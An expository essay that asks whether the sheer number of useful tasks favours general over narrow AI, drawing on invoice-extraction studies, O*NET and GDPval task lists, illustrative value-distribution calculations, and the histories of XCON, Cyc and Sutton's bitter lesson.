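# Narrow or general AI: does the number of useful tasks decide the choice?

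## What is the choice between narrow and general AI?

Engineers can build a separate artificial intelligence (AI) system for each task, such as playing chess or spotting card fraud. Such a system is usually called narrow or task-specific AI. Engineers can also train one system on very broad data and use it for many tasks, including some that nobody had in mind when training began. This is called general or general-purpose AI. Most real systems fall somewhere between the two.

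The choice between narrow and general AI is nearly as old as the field. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) quotes a 1958 remark by Friedberg, an early writer on machines that learn. Friedberg argued that if a machine is ever to translate languages or direct an organisation, people must either turn these activities into an exact science and spell out every step, or build a machine that doesn't need the steps spelled out. A common argument for general systems adds that useful tasks are too numerous and change too often for anyone to spell them all out. A task is a piece of work with a recognisable goal and some way to tell success from failure. The task space is all the tasks that someone would find useful, including variants and tasks that do not exist yet.

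### Checking an invoice, four ways

A company that buys from many suppliers receives a steady flow of invoices. Someone has to read the number, date and total on each one and compare them with what the company ordered. Software can do the reading in at least four ways.

The oldest approach is hand-engineering, in which people write the system's rules. *Invoice Information Extraction* (Yashwant, Paikray et al., 2025) describes the usual setup. Character-recognition software turns the scanned page into text. One rule then searches the text for a string that begins with "INV-", and another searches for a date in a fixed format. For a supplier whose layout never changes, a template specifies the exact area of the page where the total appears. This works well on known layouts, but every new layout needs a new template, and suppliers have no reason to use the same layout.

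Engineers can also train a model only for this job. They collect invoices on which people have marked the right answers, and a learning algorithm finds the patterns that link page to answer. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called supervised learning, as typical of task-specific AI, where particular training data express an intended task and the aim is a system that performs it. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) describes an earlier system of this type for Spanish electricity bills. It moved an eleven-word window along the text and classified the word in the middle. Its precision, the share of extracted values that are correct, was 91.86% on layouts from its training data but fell to 67.20% on a layout absent from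 that data.

Another approach starts with pretraining, a broad first stage of training that is not aimed at invoices. In this stage, a language model learns to predict text by filling in words that the training software has hidden in a very large collection of writing. The original text supplies the answers, so nobody has to label anything. Fine-tuning is further training of the same model on data for a chosen task or behaviour. LayoutLM, a well-known document model, was pretrained on many document images, with each word's position on the page as part of the input. Developers typically fine-tune models of this family for a particular job, such as processing invoices or receipts.

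Fine-tuning can continue with reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error against a reward. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026) applies this to receipts. The model first learns from worked examples, then proposes values for 19 fields on each document. A fixed formula gives up to 1 point for a value that matches the true one, 0.3 for correctly leaving an absent field blank, and 0 for missing a value that is there. The reward is the average score across the fields. The model produces a group of answers for each document, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025) describes this procedure for a related task. For longer jobs in a simulated workplace with its own files and software, the workplace and its automatic grader together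 form an RL environment.

Finally, the company can use a general model without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model picks up the task from instructions or examples in the prompt (the text that the user supplies), which is called in-context learning. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, while a few-shot prompt also contains a handful of worked examples. Gómez and Sánchez gave two general models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Mistral-small, the text of each bill and a list describing the fields to find. Zero-shot precision was 81.27% for Gemini and 76.59% for Mistral. It rose to 95.24% and 91.50% when the prompt included three worked examples with table-like layouts and the models were tested on bills with quite different layouts.

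Those last figures are far higher than the purpose-built classifier's 67.20% on an unfamiliar layout, but the comparison is loose because the bills were synthetic and the two experiments used different unfamiliar layouts. Without examples, both general models did worse than the classifier did on layouts it was trained on. The models in that test were also old by 2026. In *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro read the page images directly and reached 96.50% accuracy on clean invoices and 87.46% on scanned receipts.

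Checking an invoice is a wider job than reading one, and how finely to divide it is a choice. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes a catalogue of business software agents with more than ten entries for invoice work, including separate agents for capture, disputes, exceptions and missing receipts. Two of the entries have identical descriptions. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, treats invoice review as a single task in which the agent compares supplier invoices with what was agreed and flags those a person should look at. The model that builds the agent isn't given the decision rule and has to learn it by asking a stakeholder. Success is still measurable, because the test scores the finished agent on 60 invoices, mostly on whether it flags the right ones.

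General models are much less reliable when the job covers accounting as a whole. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions, inside mock companies with accounting systems and stray PDFs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 56.4% against rubrics written by accountants.

### Training for the task, or generalising to it

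In *AGI safety from first principles* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020) distinguished narrow from general AI by where a system's ability comes from. Under what he called the task-based approach, a system does well at many tasks because its makers have optimised it for each of them. Under the generalisation-based approach, a system can understand a new task with little or no training on it, by generalising from earlier experience.

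Ngo compared the task-based approach to how people harnessed electricity. Electricity is a powerful and general technology, yet somebody has to design each application of it. Ordinary software is similar, since a computer can process almost anything, but only after a programmer has written detailed instructions. Ngo also put the game-playing programs of the time in this group, because each learned to play StarCraft or Go superbly through vast experience of that same game. His example of generalisation was GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. It was trained to predict the next word, and it then achieved the best results of its day on several other language tasks without any fine-tuning for them.

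Invoice templates and the electricity-bill classifier are clearly task-based, and a general model that works from a prompt clearly relies on generalisation. A pretrained model that engineers have fine-tuned on invoices is harder to classify. Wang and colleagues count it as general-purpose because it still relies on the internal representation of language it learned in pretraining, and because fine-tuning modifies a working model, whereas developers of task-specific systems would normally rebuild from scratch. The answer under Ngo's criterion would depend on how much of the model's skill came from the invoices.

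Ngo treated his two approaches as parts of a spectrum because people divide up tasks somewhat arbitrarily. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, trained by playing against itself and was then tested against humans, who use other strategies and styles. This can be described as a single task, playing the game, or as two tasks, with AlphaZero generalising from self-play to human opponents. Nothing in the program determines which description is right. But self-play and play against humans are similar, whereas much economically important work would require generalising between far less similar tasks. The electricity bills are ambiguous in the same way, since a new layout could be a new instance of the old task or a new task, but the drop to 67.20% is a serious failure on either description.

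Where data are plentiful, he expected the task-based approach to produce superhuman self-driving cars and perhaps to handle most of the individual tasks in medicine and law. He doubted it would work as well for jobs like running a company. A chief executive's decisions depend on the industry, the firm's culture, its competitors and how all of these will change. Nobody can simulate these factors well enough to generate training data in bulk, and there are too few chief executives to learn from directly. He expected machines to become able to do such jobs by developing planning and learning skills on other tasks with plentiful data, then applying them to these jobs.

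### Why high skill does not show generality

A system's score on a task reveals little about where it lies on this spectrum. Much of Chollet's paper explains why. He distinguishes skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and calls only the latter intelligence. Measuring it requires considering how much skill a system attains over a range of tasks, how much those tasks differ from what the system encountered before, and how much built-in knowledge and experience it needed.

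Chollet argues that developers can give a system skill through prior knowledge or training data alone. For example, an engineer can use prior knowledge to write a chatbot as a long list of if-then statements, one for each expected question. It will answer those questions perfectly, but the answers reflect the engineer's intelligence rather than the chatbot's. To illustrate the use of data, Chollet describes a large lookup table that stores the right action for every situation seen so far and handles a new situation by using the entry for the nearest stored one. Any video game can supply unlimited training data, which would let the table reach any level of play. Its ability to generalise would never improve, because that depends on the rule for measuring nearness, which is fixed from the start.

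Chollet's real-world example was OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days. Chollet concluded in 2019, before the large language models now at the centre of the debate appeared, that deep-learning systems in general resembled the lookup table.

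Chollet grants that task performance is the right measure if the whole aim is to handle the task as first specified, so a firm that only wants its invoices read needs no other measure. The measure fails when the system must cope with situations that its makers did not foresee. He therefore grades generalisation by the kind of novelty involved. Local generalisation covers new cases of a known task, such as an unseen invoice in a familiar layout. Broad generalisation covers unforeseen situations across a whole field of activity, as a car that could drive anywhere would need. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. At each grade it matters whether the situation is new to the developers as well as to the system, since otherwise the system may succeed only because they prepared it for that situation.

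Chollet proposed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of abstract visual puzzles, to test how efficiently a system acquires skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the fair worry that a test so closely tied to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead. But the distinction between having a skill and acquiring it does not depend on ARC.

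A coarser scale is often enough to describe actual systems. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose five levels of generality, plus a zero level for systems that cannot do any task. Their example models have since had several successors.

| Level | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, with no carry-over even to close neighbours | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program |
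| G.2 | Master a closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Work across domains that call on different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Work across the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | Do the entire range of human cognitive tasks | None |

The scale measures the breadth of a system's abilities but not their quality. AlphaGo is at the bottom, yet it plays Go better than the chatbots two levels above it do almost anything.

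### The argument in premises

The case for general systems from the number of useful tasks has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Useful tasks are too many, too varied and too changeable for people to specify them one by one.
2. Building a separate system for each task costs too much.
3. Skill transfers between tasks, so that training on some improves performance on others, including tasks absent from the training.
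4. Humans show that such transfer is possible, since people do modern work with abilities that evolved before the work existed.
5. Therefore general systems will do most of the useful work that machines do.

The cost premise had a concrete basis when general language models were new. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, observed that strong performance on a task typically required fine-tuning on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of that task, whereas a person can usually begin a language task after one brief instruction.

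Each premise could be false independently of the others. Even if people cannot list every useful task, a short list may cover most of the value, leaving rare or low-value tasks that few would pay to automate. Specialists may be affordable even for countless tasks if they become cheap to build; in *AppSci-Bench*, a language model builds the invoice checker. Transfer may help only with tasks close to the training tasks, or it may be negative, so that training on one task harms performance on another. Human versatility could depend on something that current machines lack, or humans could be less versatile than they think.

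Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is ambiguous, because "most of the useful work" can mean most tasks by number or most by value. General systems could take over the many less valuable tasks while specialized systems kept the few that pay best.

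## How many useful tasks are there, and can they be listed?

The first premise is that people cannot specify all useful tasks one by one. They have at least tried to do so for paid work. The list economists use most is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of American occupations and the tasks in each.

### What two existing lists contain

O\*NET's *Occupation Data* file lists 1,016 occupations, and 923 have detailed data, according to the news page O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026). The August 2026 edition of O\*NET's *Task Statements* has 18,838 entries, about 20 for each of those 923 occupations. Each entry is a short description, such as "analyze data to determine feasibility of product proposals", and belongs to only one occupation, so occupations that involve much the same work have separate entries. A task is core if at least 67% of the surveyed workers call it relevant to their job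 and they rate its importance at 3 or more out of 5 on average. All other tasks are supplemental.

OpenAI built a different kind of list to test AI models on paid work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if a language model classed at least 60% of its tasks as digital. The 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Experts take seven hours on average to complete one.

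A GDPval entry is therefore a single assignment that someone could start today, while an O\*NET entry is a category that covers many such assignments. GDPval has only 30 tasks for each occupation, and Patwardhan and colleagues describe it as a limited first cut. They left out manual work and anything that needs extensive tacit knowledge (know-how that people have but rarely write down), private personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. The excluded work takes up a good part of an ordinary week in most offices.

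### One entry, many jobs

"Write fiction or nonfiction prose" is one of the 18,838 statements. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain the difference between a task and a task instance. The statement is the task, and writing the third chapter of a particular novel is an instance of it. But many kinds of prose fall between the two, such as biographies, thrillers and company histories, and they have different tests of success. A biographer, unlike a novelist, fails by inventing a conversation.

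Data on AI use suggest how much one heading can cover. Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations with its Claude models into more than 30 categories by what they produced. Blog posts and articles, marketing content, academic papers and creative writing were separate categories, though much of their content is fiction or nonfiction prose. Creative writing for personal purposes was mostly fan fiction, poetry and invented worlds. At work it was mostly scripts for short videos, screenplays and speeches. These could be divided further, for example by separating wedding speeches from budget speeches.

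The figure of 18,838 therefore depends heavily on how analysts wrote the statements. If each statement covered, say, 50 jobs that a worker would regard as different, a list of those jobs would have over 940,000 entries. Nobody has a rule for when two jobs are different enough to count separately, so there is no correct total.

Because O\*NET describes occupations, it also leaves out useful things that people do without pay. Anthropic (2026) reported that personal requests, including questions about home maintenance and comparisons of products, made up 42% of conversations on its chat service, Claude.ai, in February 2026.

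### Why the list stays incomplete

Listing a task can mean either naming it or specifying it. "Decide whether to close a factory" names something a chief executive does, but the name doesn't help anyone build a system for the job, because it doesn't supply the training data that Ngo pointed out is lacking. A list could name every task and still leave almost all the work of specifying them undone.

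A much smaller task can have the same problem. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work included looking at microscope slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem for deep learning and that a system for this task would be easy to train. Patel answered that a laboratory wouldn't gain from a custom training process for its own way of preparing slides, then another for its next small task. He thinks that a job contains a hundred such tasks a day, and that they differ from person to person and from day to day.

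The AI researcher was right that reading the slides is an ordinary classification problem once someone has named the task and collected labelled images. The example therefore does not show that the task is impossible to specify. Patel's objection is partly about cost, which is a separate premise. His example is relevant here because only someone working in the laboratory would notice the task. A national database would at best have an entry for examining specimens, and would omit the important detail of how this laboratory's slides make other things look like macrophages. Patel accepts that skill with common tools such as web browsers is worth training in once for everybody.

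Some broader evidence suggests that context of this kind matters. The GDPval tasks come with their full context in the prompt, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real work, finding out what the task is often takes effort. When they removed some of the context, the models did worse. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, people with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that requires judgment and awareness of the situation. These are the opinions of people who chose to use Claude and answer a survey. They also concern what AI can do, and a patient person may still be able to write down a task that current models fail at.

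Conditions also combine. Suppose the invoices in the earlier example vary in six respects: language, layout, currency, tax rules, type of goods and type of error. If each has only ten possible values, there are 10⁶, or one million, combinations. No company will ever see most of them, but it can't tell in advance which ones will arrive. Testing a checker on a thousand combinations covers 0.1% of the total.

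New work also appears. O\*NET's *Emerging Tasks* file holds 338 new or revised statements awaiting future data collection. Analysts write them from workers' comments, research into new technologies and information from professional associations. O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* shows that an earlier release included new statements about drones for 55 occupations. The main list still grows slowly. It had 18,796 statements in December 2025 and a net 42 more by August 2026. That may reflect the speed of the survey more than the speed at which work changes, since the August release updated task ratings for only 205 occupations.

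Work changes a lot over decades. In *New Frontiers*, the economist David Autor and his co-authors compared job titles in successive US census indexes and found that most employment in 2018 was in specialties introduced after 1940. A new job title may only be a narrower name for old work, though, and tasks can also change while titles stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier research by Autor and others showing that American work shifted from routine tasks towards analysis and dealing with people between 1960 and 1998. Most of that shift took place within occupations, so a comparison of job titles would have missed it.

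Analysts can still maintain a list. They can add drone inspection once people are doing it, though the list will be some years behind. The delay matters more to someone who wants a machine ready when the new task first appears. Context is the more serious obstacle to task-by-task design, because even more frequent surveys would not record what is peculiar to each workplace.

### Shared parts and standard forms

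A long list of tasks exaggerates the variety of work if the same activities keep recurring in it. O\*NET links its task statements to "detailed work activities", which different occupations can share, and groups these under two broader levels of activity. *The atomic structure of work (2026)* breaks O\*NET work into smaller "micro-actions" and clusters them. Either approach suggests that engineers could build narrow systems for components of tasks, such as reading a table or finding a record, and combine them as needed, rather than build one system per task.

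On this view, the million invoices reduce to far fewer cases. If the six respects don't affect one another, a checker needs to handle only 60 conditions, ten for each respect. If they matter in pairs, it needs to handle 1,500, because there are 15 pairs with 100 combinations each. It needs to handle the full million only if all six interact at once. Real invoices are probably much nearer to the low end. Tax rules interact with the type of goods, since many countries tax food and furniture differently, but the language of an invoice has no effect on whether the total is correct.

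How far this goes depends on whether activities with the same name require the same skill. "Inspect an image" describes both the biologist's search for macrophages and an engineer's search for cracks in a weld, but a system that does one may be useless for the other. A person or a system must also decide which components a new job needs and in what order, and this is most of the chief executive's job.

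Firms can also change the work to suit the machine. Manufacturers print barcodes on packets, so a supermarket checkout doesn't need software that recognises every product from every angle. A large customer can likewise accept only electronic invoices with fixed, named fields, which removes the difficult task of reading many different layouts.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work (2026)* gives indirect evidence on this. It examined work as a sequence of steps and found that AI is more likely to carry out a step if it also carries out the steps on either side. The association was weaker for steps two places away, and it held when the study's prompts were reworded. Firms may prefer to automate several steps in a row because handing work back and forth between people and machines is a nuisance. But the association would also appear if neighbouring steps were simply alike.

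Standardisation works best for an organisation that controls its surroundings and expects them to stay the same. A hospital that runs the same test every day might sensibly fix one method of preparing slides and train a classifier for it. The biologist's laboratory could do this too, but a research laboratory changes its methods when its questions change. The large customer will still receive some paper invoices from small suppliers, and a person or a more flexible system must handle them.

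### How quickly value falls from task to task

Even an endless list would be no obstacle if its first few entries held nearly all the value. Whether they do depends on how quickly value falls further down the list, as a made-up example can show.

Suppose that there are exactly one million useful tasks, ranked from the most valuable to the least. In one version, value falls as 1/rank: the second task is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and the thousandth a thousandth as much. The share of all value in the top *k* tasks is then

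(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000).

In the other version, value falls as 1/rank², so the second task is worth a quarter as much as the first, and the third a ninth as much.

| Tasks covered | Share of value if it falls as 1/rank | Share of value if it falls as 1/rank squared |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 52% | 99.94% |
| Top 10,000 | 68% | 99.99% |
| Top 100,000 | 84% | more than 99.99% |

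With the steeper fall, the case for narrow systems is very strong. Ten systems, one for each of the ten best tasks, would capture 94% of the value, leaving only 6% for the other 999,990 tasks. With the gentler fall, a thousand systems would capture only 52%. Each further 16 percentage points would require ten times as many systems, so reaching 68% would take another 9,000, and reaching 84% would take 90,000 more. The last 16% would be spread over a long tail of 900,000 tasks, each worth very little.

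The total number of tasks affects the top tasks' share of the value much less than how quickly value falls with rank. With 100 million tasks instead of one million, the top 1,000 would hold 39% of the value under the 1/rank rule, down from 52%. Under the steeper rule, their share would barely change. But if value fell only as one over the square root of rank, the top 1,000 of a million tasks would hold about 3%. People who argue for general systems by citing the number of tasks therefore leave out the more important quantity, the rate of decline.

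### What is known about the real tail

Records of AI use come closest to a real curve of this kind, because they show how often people use AI for each of thousands of tasks. In a sample from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 O\*NET tasks on Claude.ai. The ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations, and the single most common, modifying software to correct errors, for 6%. Among records from businesses and developers using Claude's programming interface (API), the top ten accounted for 32%, and correcting software errors for one in ten. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana, 2025) found that 5% of tasks accounted for 59% of interactions in an earlier set of four million Claude conversations.

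Although these figures show concentration, the tail of use looks long. If the use of 3,000 tasks fell exactly as 1/rank, as in the first illustrative curve, the top task would have 12% of use, the top ten 34% and the top 5% of tasks about 65%. The API figures are close to that, assuming a similar number of tasks there, and the Claude.ai figures are a little less concentrated. Under the 1/rank squared rule, the top ten would have 94%, far above both.

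The distribution changes over time, however. The top ten tasks' share on Claude.ai rose from 21% in January 2025 to 24% that November, then dropped to 19% in February 2026, while on the API it was 33%. Anthropic attributes the drop partly to less coursework, more casual users and programming moving from Claude.ai to the API. The move to the API also complicates the measurement, because Claude Code, the company's programming tool, splits work into smaller requests that Anthropic's software labels as separate tasks. The same programming can therefore look concentrated or spread out depending on how a product divides it.

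How often people use Claude for a task is also a poor guide to that task's value across the economy. Claude's users are not typical workers, and they bring it the work it does well. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, but those occupations employ about 4% of American workers. These figures also count every conversation equally, regardless of how much the work is worth.

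Anthropic matches each conversation to an O\*NET statement, so a kind of work that is missing from O\*NET can't appear as a new task in the results. Almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, which could mean that people were running out of new things to ask for or, equally, that new kinds of request were being matched to existing statements. The categories can also be very broad. The most common one, correcting errors in software, includes both a misplaced comma on a web page and a fault that appears only when two bank transfers arrive at the same instant. The ranking doesn't show how value is distributed among the jobs within a category, and someone would have to build or train a narrow system for those individual jobs.

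The best attempt so far to weight tasks across the whole range of occupations uses working time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated how workers in 876 occupations divide their day among nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks. O\*NET surveys record how often workers do each task but not how long it takes, so the researchers asked a language model to compare every pair of tasks in an occupation and pick the one that takes longer to do once. They then used a linear program, a standard method for finding the best numbers under a set of constraints, to assign durations that respected this ranking and added up to a seven-hour day.

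Their results show that a simple count of tasks can mislead. Researchers often measure an occupation's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks on which a language model could save substantial time. For massage therapists, the usual weighting gives 44%, because keeping records and writing treatment plans are listed as separate tasks, but those tasks take up only 16% of the working day. For actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, the count understates exposure, since the 37% of tasks that are highly exposed fill 89% of their time. A few tasks can dominate a job, and the length of the task list doesn't show which jobs these are.

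The durations are estimates. For 64% of occupations, the researchers had to drop part of the model's ranking before the program could find a solution. They also asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations to rank tasks by length. The workers' rankings agreed moderately with the researchers' ranking, at 0.50 to 0.66 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Individual workers agreed with their group about as well.

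The time a task takes does not measure its value. A hospital pays a surgeon the same for an hour of operating as for an hour of paperwork, but the two hours are not worth the same to patients. GDPval assigns each of its tasks a dollar figure by multiplying the time an expert needs by the median hourly wage. It does not include how often each task comes up, so these figures cannot be added up to describe the economy.

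Nobody appears to have measured how the value of useful work is distributed across tasks. A rough start would be to combine the time estimates with employment and wage figures, and so rank about 18,000 statements by what employers pay for them. That ranking would cover only work that people already do for pay. It would omit useful tasks that nobody does now because a person's time costs too much, and there are probably many of these at the low-value end, where the two curves in the example differ most.

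## What happened when people wrote the knowledge in by hand?

From the 1970s onward, engineers tried to specify difficult professional tasks in full. They questioned experts, wrote the experts' knowledge down as rules, and called the resulting programs expert systems. MYCIN, an early and famous one, used rules that linked symptoms to diseases, then proposed a treatment. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) pointed out in *Expert Systems* that MYCIN had no model of how a disease causes its symptoms or why a treatment helps.

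The best-known commercial expert system configured computers. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of its VAX computers individually, so most orders were one of a kind. A typical order had about 90 components, and someone had to add any missing parts and work out where everything would go. Digital had already failed to automate this work with ordinary programming. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took on the problem in December 1978. He called his program R1, and its production version became known as XCON.

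### How the rules worked

McDermott (1980), in *R1*, translates two of the program's rules into English. One of them, with its eight conditions simplified, is roughly this:

> If the current job is to put modules into slots, the chosen module connects terminals, a suitable board has enough free slots, and the module has no panel space yet, then start checking the panel space.

The program has a working memory, which at first contains little more than the list of parts on the order. In each cycle, the program compares the conditions of all its rules with working memory, picks one rule whose conditions hold, and carries out that rule's action. The action changes working memory, so different rules may apply in the next cycle. The rule above switches the program to a new subtask, panel space, which has its own group of rules. A subtask is finished when no more of its rules apply. In a 1979 test,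 an average order took 1,056 cycles and two and a half minutes of computer time.

Nobody had to write out the steps for every possible order, because each order produced its own sequence of steps. In principle, a programmer could also add knowledge to the program by writing one new rule, without changing the others.

### Why it was hard to finish

McDermott spent a few days learning the basics of the job, studied two manuals, and wrote a prototype of about 250 rules in roughly three months. It handled simple orders correctly. From its mistakes on harder ones, he guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, but the number of rules tripled over the next five months. McDermott observed in *The Formative Years* that special situations required twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

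The experts had left these situations out because people who are good at a job often can't state what they know until a particular case brings it to mind. McDermott therefore ran orders through the program and asked the experts to criticise the results. An expert who saw a bad configuration could explain what was wrong with it and usually thought of several related cases, each of which became a new rule. This method works, but only as fast as people can get knowledge out of other people, and a faster computer doesn't help. AI researchers call this limit the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

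It also finds only the gaps that the test cases expose. When six experts checked the program's work on 50 real orders, they spent eight hours on the first and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes. All were easy to fix, and ten concerned details finer than human configurers normally worked out. Digital put the program into regular use in January 1980 and continued to find mistakes.

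Rules also turned out to depend on one another more than they appeared to. When two rules applied and one was a more specific version of the other, the program chose the specific one. This let a programmer handle an exception without deleting the general rule, but the exception could make other rules give wrong results. Suppose an old rule puts every disk controller in the first free slot, and a programmer adds an exception for one model that must go in the last slot. An unchanged third rule that chooses cables on the assumption that controllers are near the front will now choose a cable that is too short. Bobrow and colleagues report that Digital's staff sometimes had to redesign whole sets of rules because of such interactions.

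The program grew from about 700 rules to about 3,500 over more than 50 person-years of work. Roughly half of the added rules refined what the program already did. The rest covered new types of computer or new duties, such as laying out cables. By a later count, the program had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 changed rules every working day. Digital's products kept changing, and Wright (1993) describes the effort of keeping the rules current and consistent as the most serious drawback of the approach. Digital eventually developed a new rule language, mainly to make changes easier.

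### What XCON earned

XCON was nevertheless a success. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the savings at $25 million a year. Neither source explains how Digital arrived at that figure, but even if each of the 50 person-years had cost $200,000, a high estimate for the period, the total would have been $10 million, less than half of one year's reported savings. Bobrow and colleagues also judged the upkeep expensive but well worth the money.

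Configuring VAX computers suited a hand-built system because the task came up thousands of times a year in much the same form, mistakes were expensive, and one company controlled the whole catalogue of parts. Recognising macrophages in one laboratory's slides would not justify spending 50 person-years on writing rules.

Even at Digital, the choice of task was partly luck. McDermott nearly started with an older family of computers, the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints. He thought the company would never have adopted the program if he had. After years of further work, XCON could configure PDP-11s too.

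### Cyc and common sense

Expert systems also failed badly outside their field. Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, gave the example of a medical program that receives a description of a rusty car and diagnoses measles. The program lacks the fact that cars don't get measles, because no doctor would think to include it. Lenat concluded that expert systems needed a shared foundation of common sense, and in 1984 he began writing one. He called the project Cyc, from "encyclopedia".

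Cyc began at MCC, a research consortium of American technology companies in Texas, and later moved to Lenat's own company, Cycorp. Its staff studied texts such as encyclopedia articles, mainly to record what the writers had assumed every reader already knew rather than the facts in the articles. For example, people stay dead after they die and can't be in two places at once. The staff wrote these statements, called assertions, in a formal language based on logic, and inference programs combined them to answer questions. Lenat planned about a decade of this work, after which he hoped Cyc would know enough to learn much of the rest by reading.

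Cyc's assertions interacted much as XCON's rules did. In one often-repeated story, Cyc processed an account of a man called Fred shaving with an electric razor. Cyc had an assertion that people have no electrical parts, but it treated "Fred while shaving" as an object that included the razor. It therefore found a contradiction and asked whether Fred was still a person while he shaved. Cyc's staff reduced such problems by dividing the knowledge into contexts, each of which had to be consistent only within itself. For example, vampires can exist in the context of *Dracula* but not in the context of medicine.

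By the late 2010s Cyc had about 25 million assertions. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2023 that building it had taken about 2,000 person-years, and outside estimates put the cost at around $200 million. Its paying users included the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to turn doctors' research questions into searches of patient records, and American government agencies, which funded work on intelligence analysis. But these applications needed a good deal of further knowledge about each customer's field, and Cyc never reached the point where it could learn mostly by reading on its own.

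The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos considers Cyc one of the most notorious failures in AI, because it grew for decades without achieving common-sense reasoning. Lenat and Marcus thought that language models could learn from it, because Cyc can set out each step behind an answer, while a language model may confidently state something false. But Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do, which makes the more favourable opinion hard to check. Domingos's criticism is easier to support, because language models have picked up a great deal of everyday knowledge from ordinary text without anyone writing it down as assertions.

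### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that efforts like these were bound to lose. He says researchers usually plan as if they will always have about as much computing power as they have now, so they try to improve a system by building in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying. But the gains level off, and the added knowledge often makes the system too complicated to benefit from more computation. Meanwhile, computation gets cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it wins. Sutton names two such methods: search, in which a program examines huge numbers of possibilities, and learning.

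As a made-up example, suppose that hand-written knowledge makes a program as good as a simpler one with ten times the computation, and that computation per dollar doubles every two years. The simpler program then catches up in 2 × log₂(10) years, or a little under seven. The hand-written knowledge is useful for the length of a research project or two, which is why people keep adding it.

Sutton gives four main cases. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, though learning from self-play was also important there. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge.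 In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and other features they thought important, then abandoned them for neural networks that learned their own features.

Sutton's cases are less clear-cut than he makes them sound. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov, also used a hand-tuned formula for judging positions that grandmasters helped to tune. Sutton also chose his cases because they fit his claim. They don't include XCON, which repaid its cost many times over before any learning system could do the job. But his claim is about the long run, and the long-run record strongly supports it.

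What the record implies about narrow and general AI is less clear. Deep Blue could only play chess. The winning methods were general in that people could apply them to many problems, but most of the resulting systems were narrow. The philosopher Toby Ord made this point about MuZero, a later DeepMind program for games, which he described as a general procedure for training a separate specialist for each game.

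### Where the human work went

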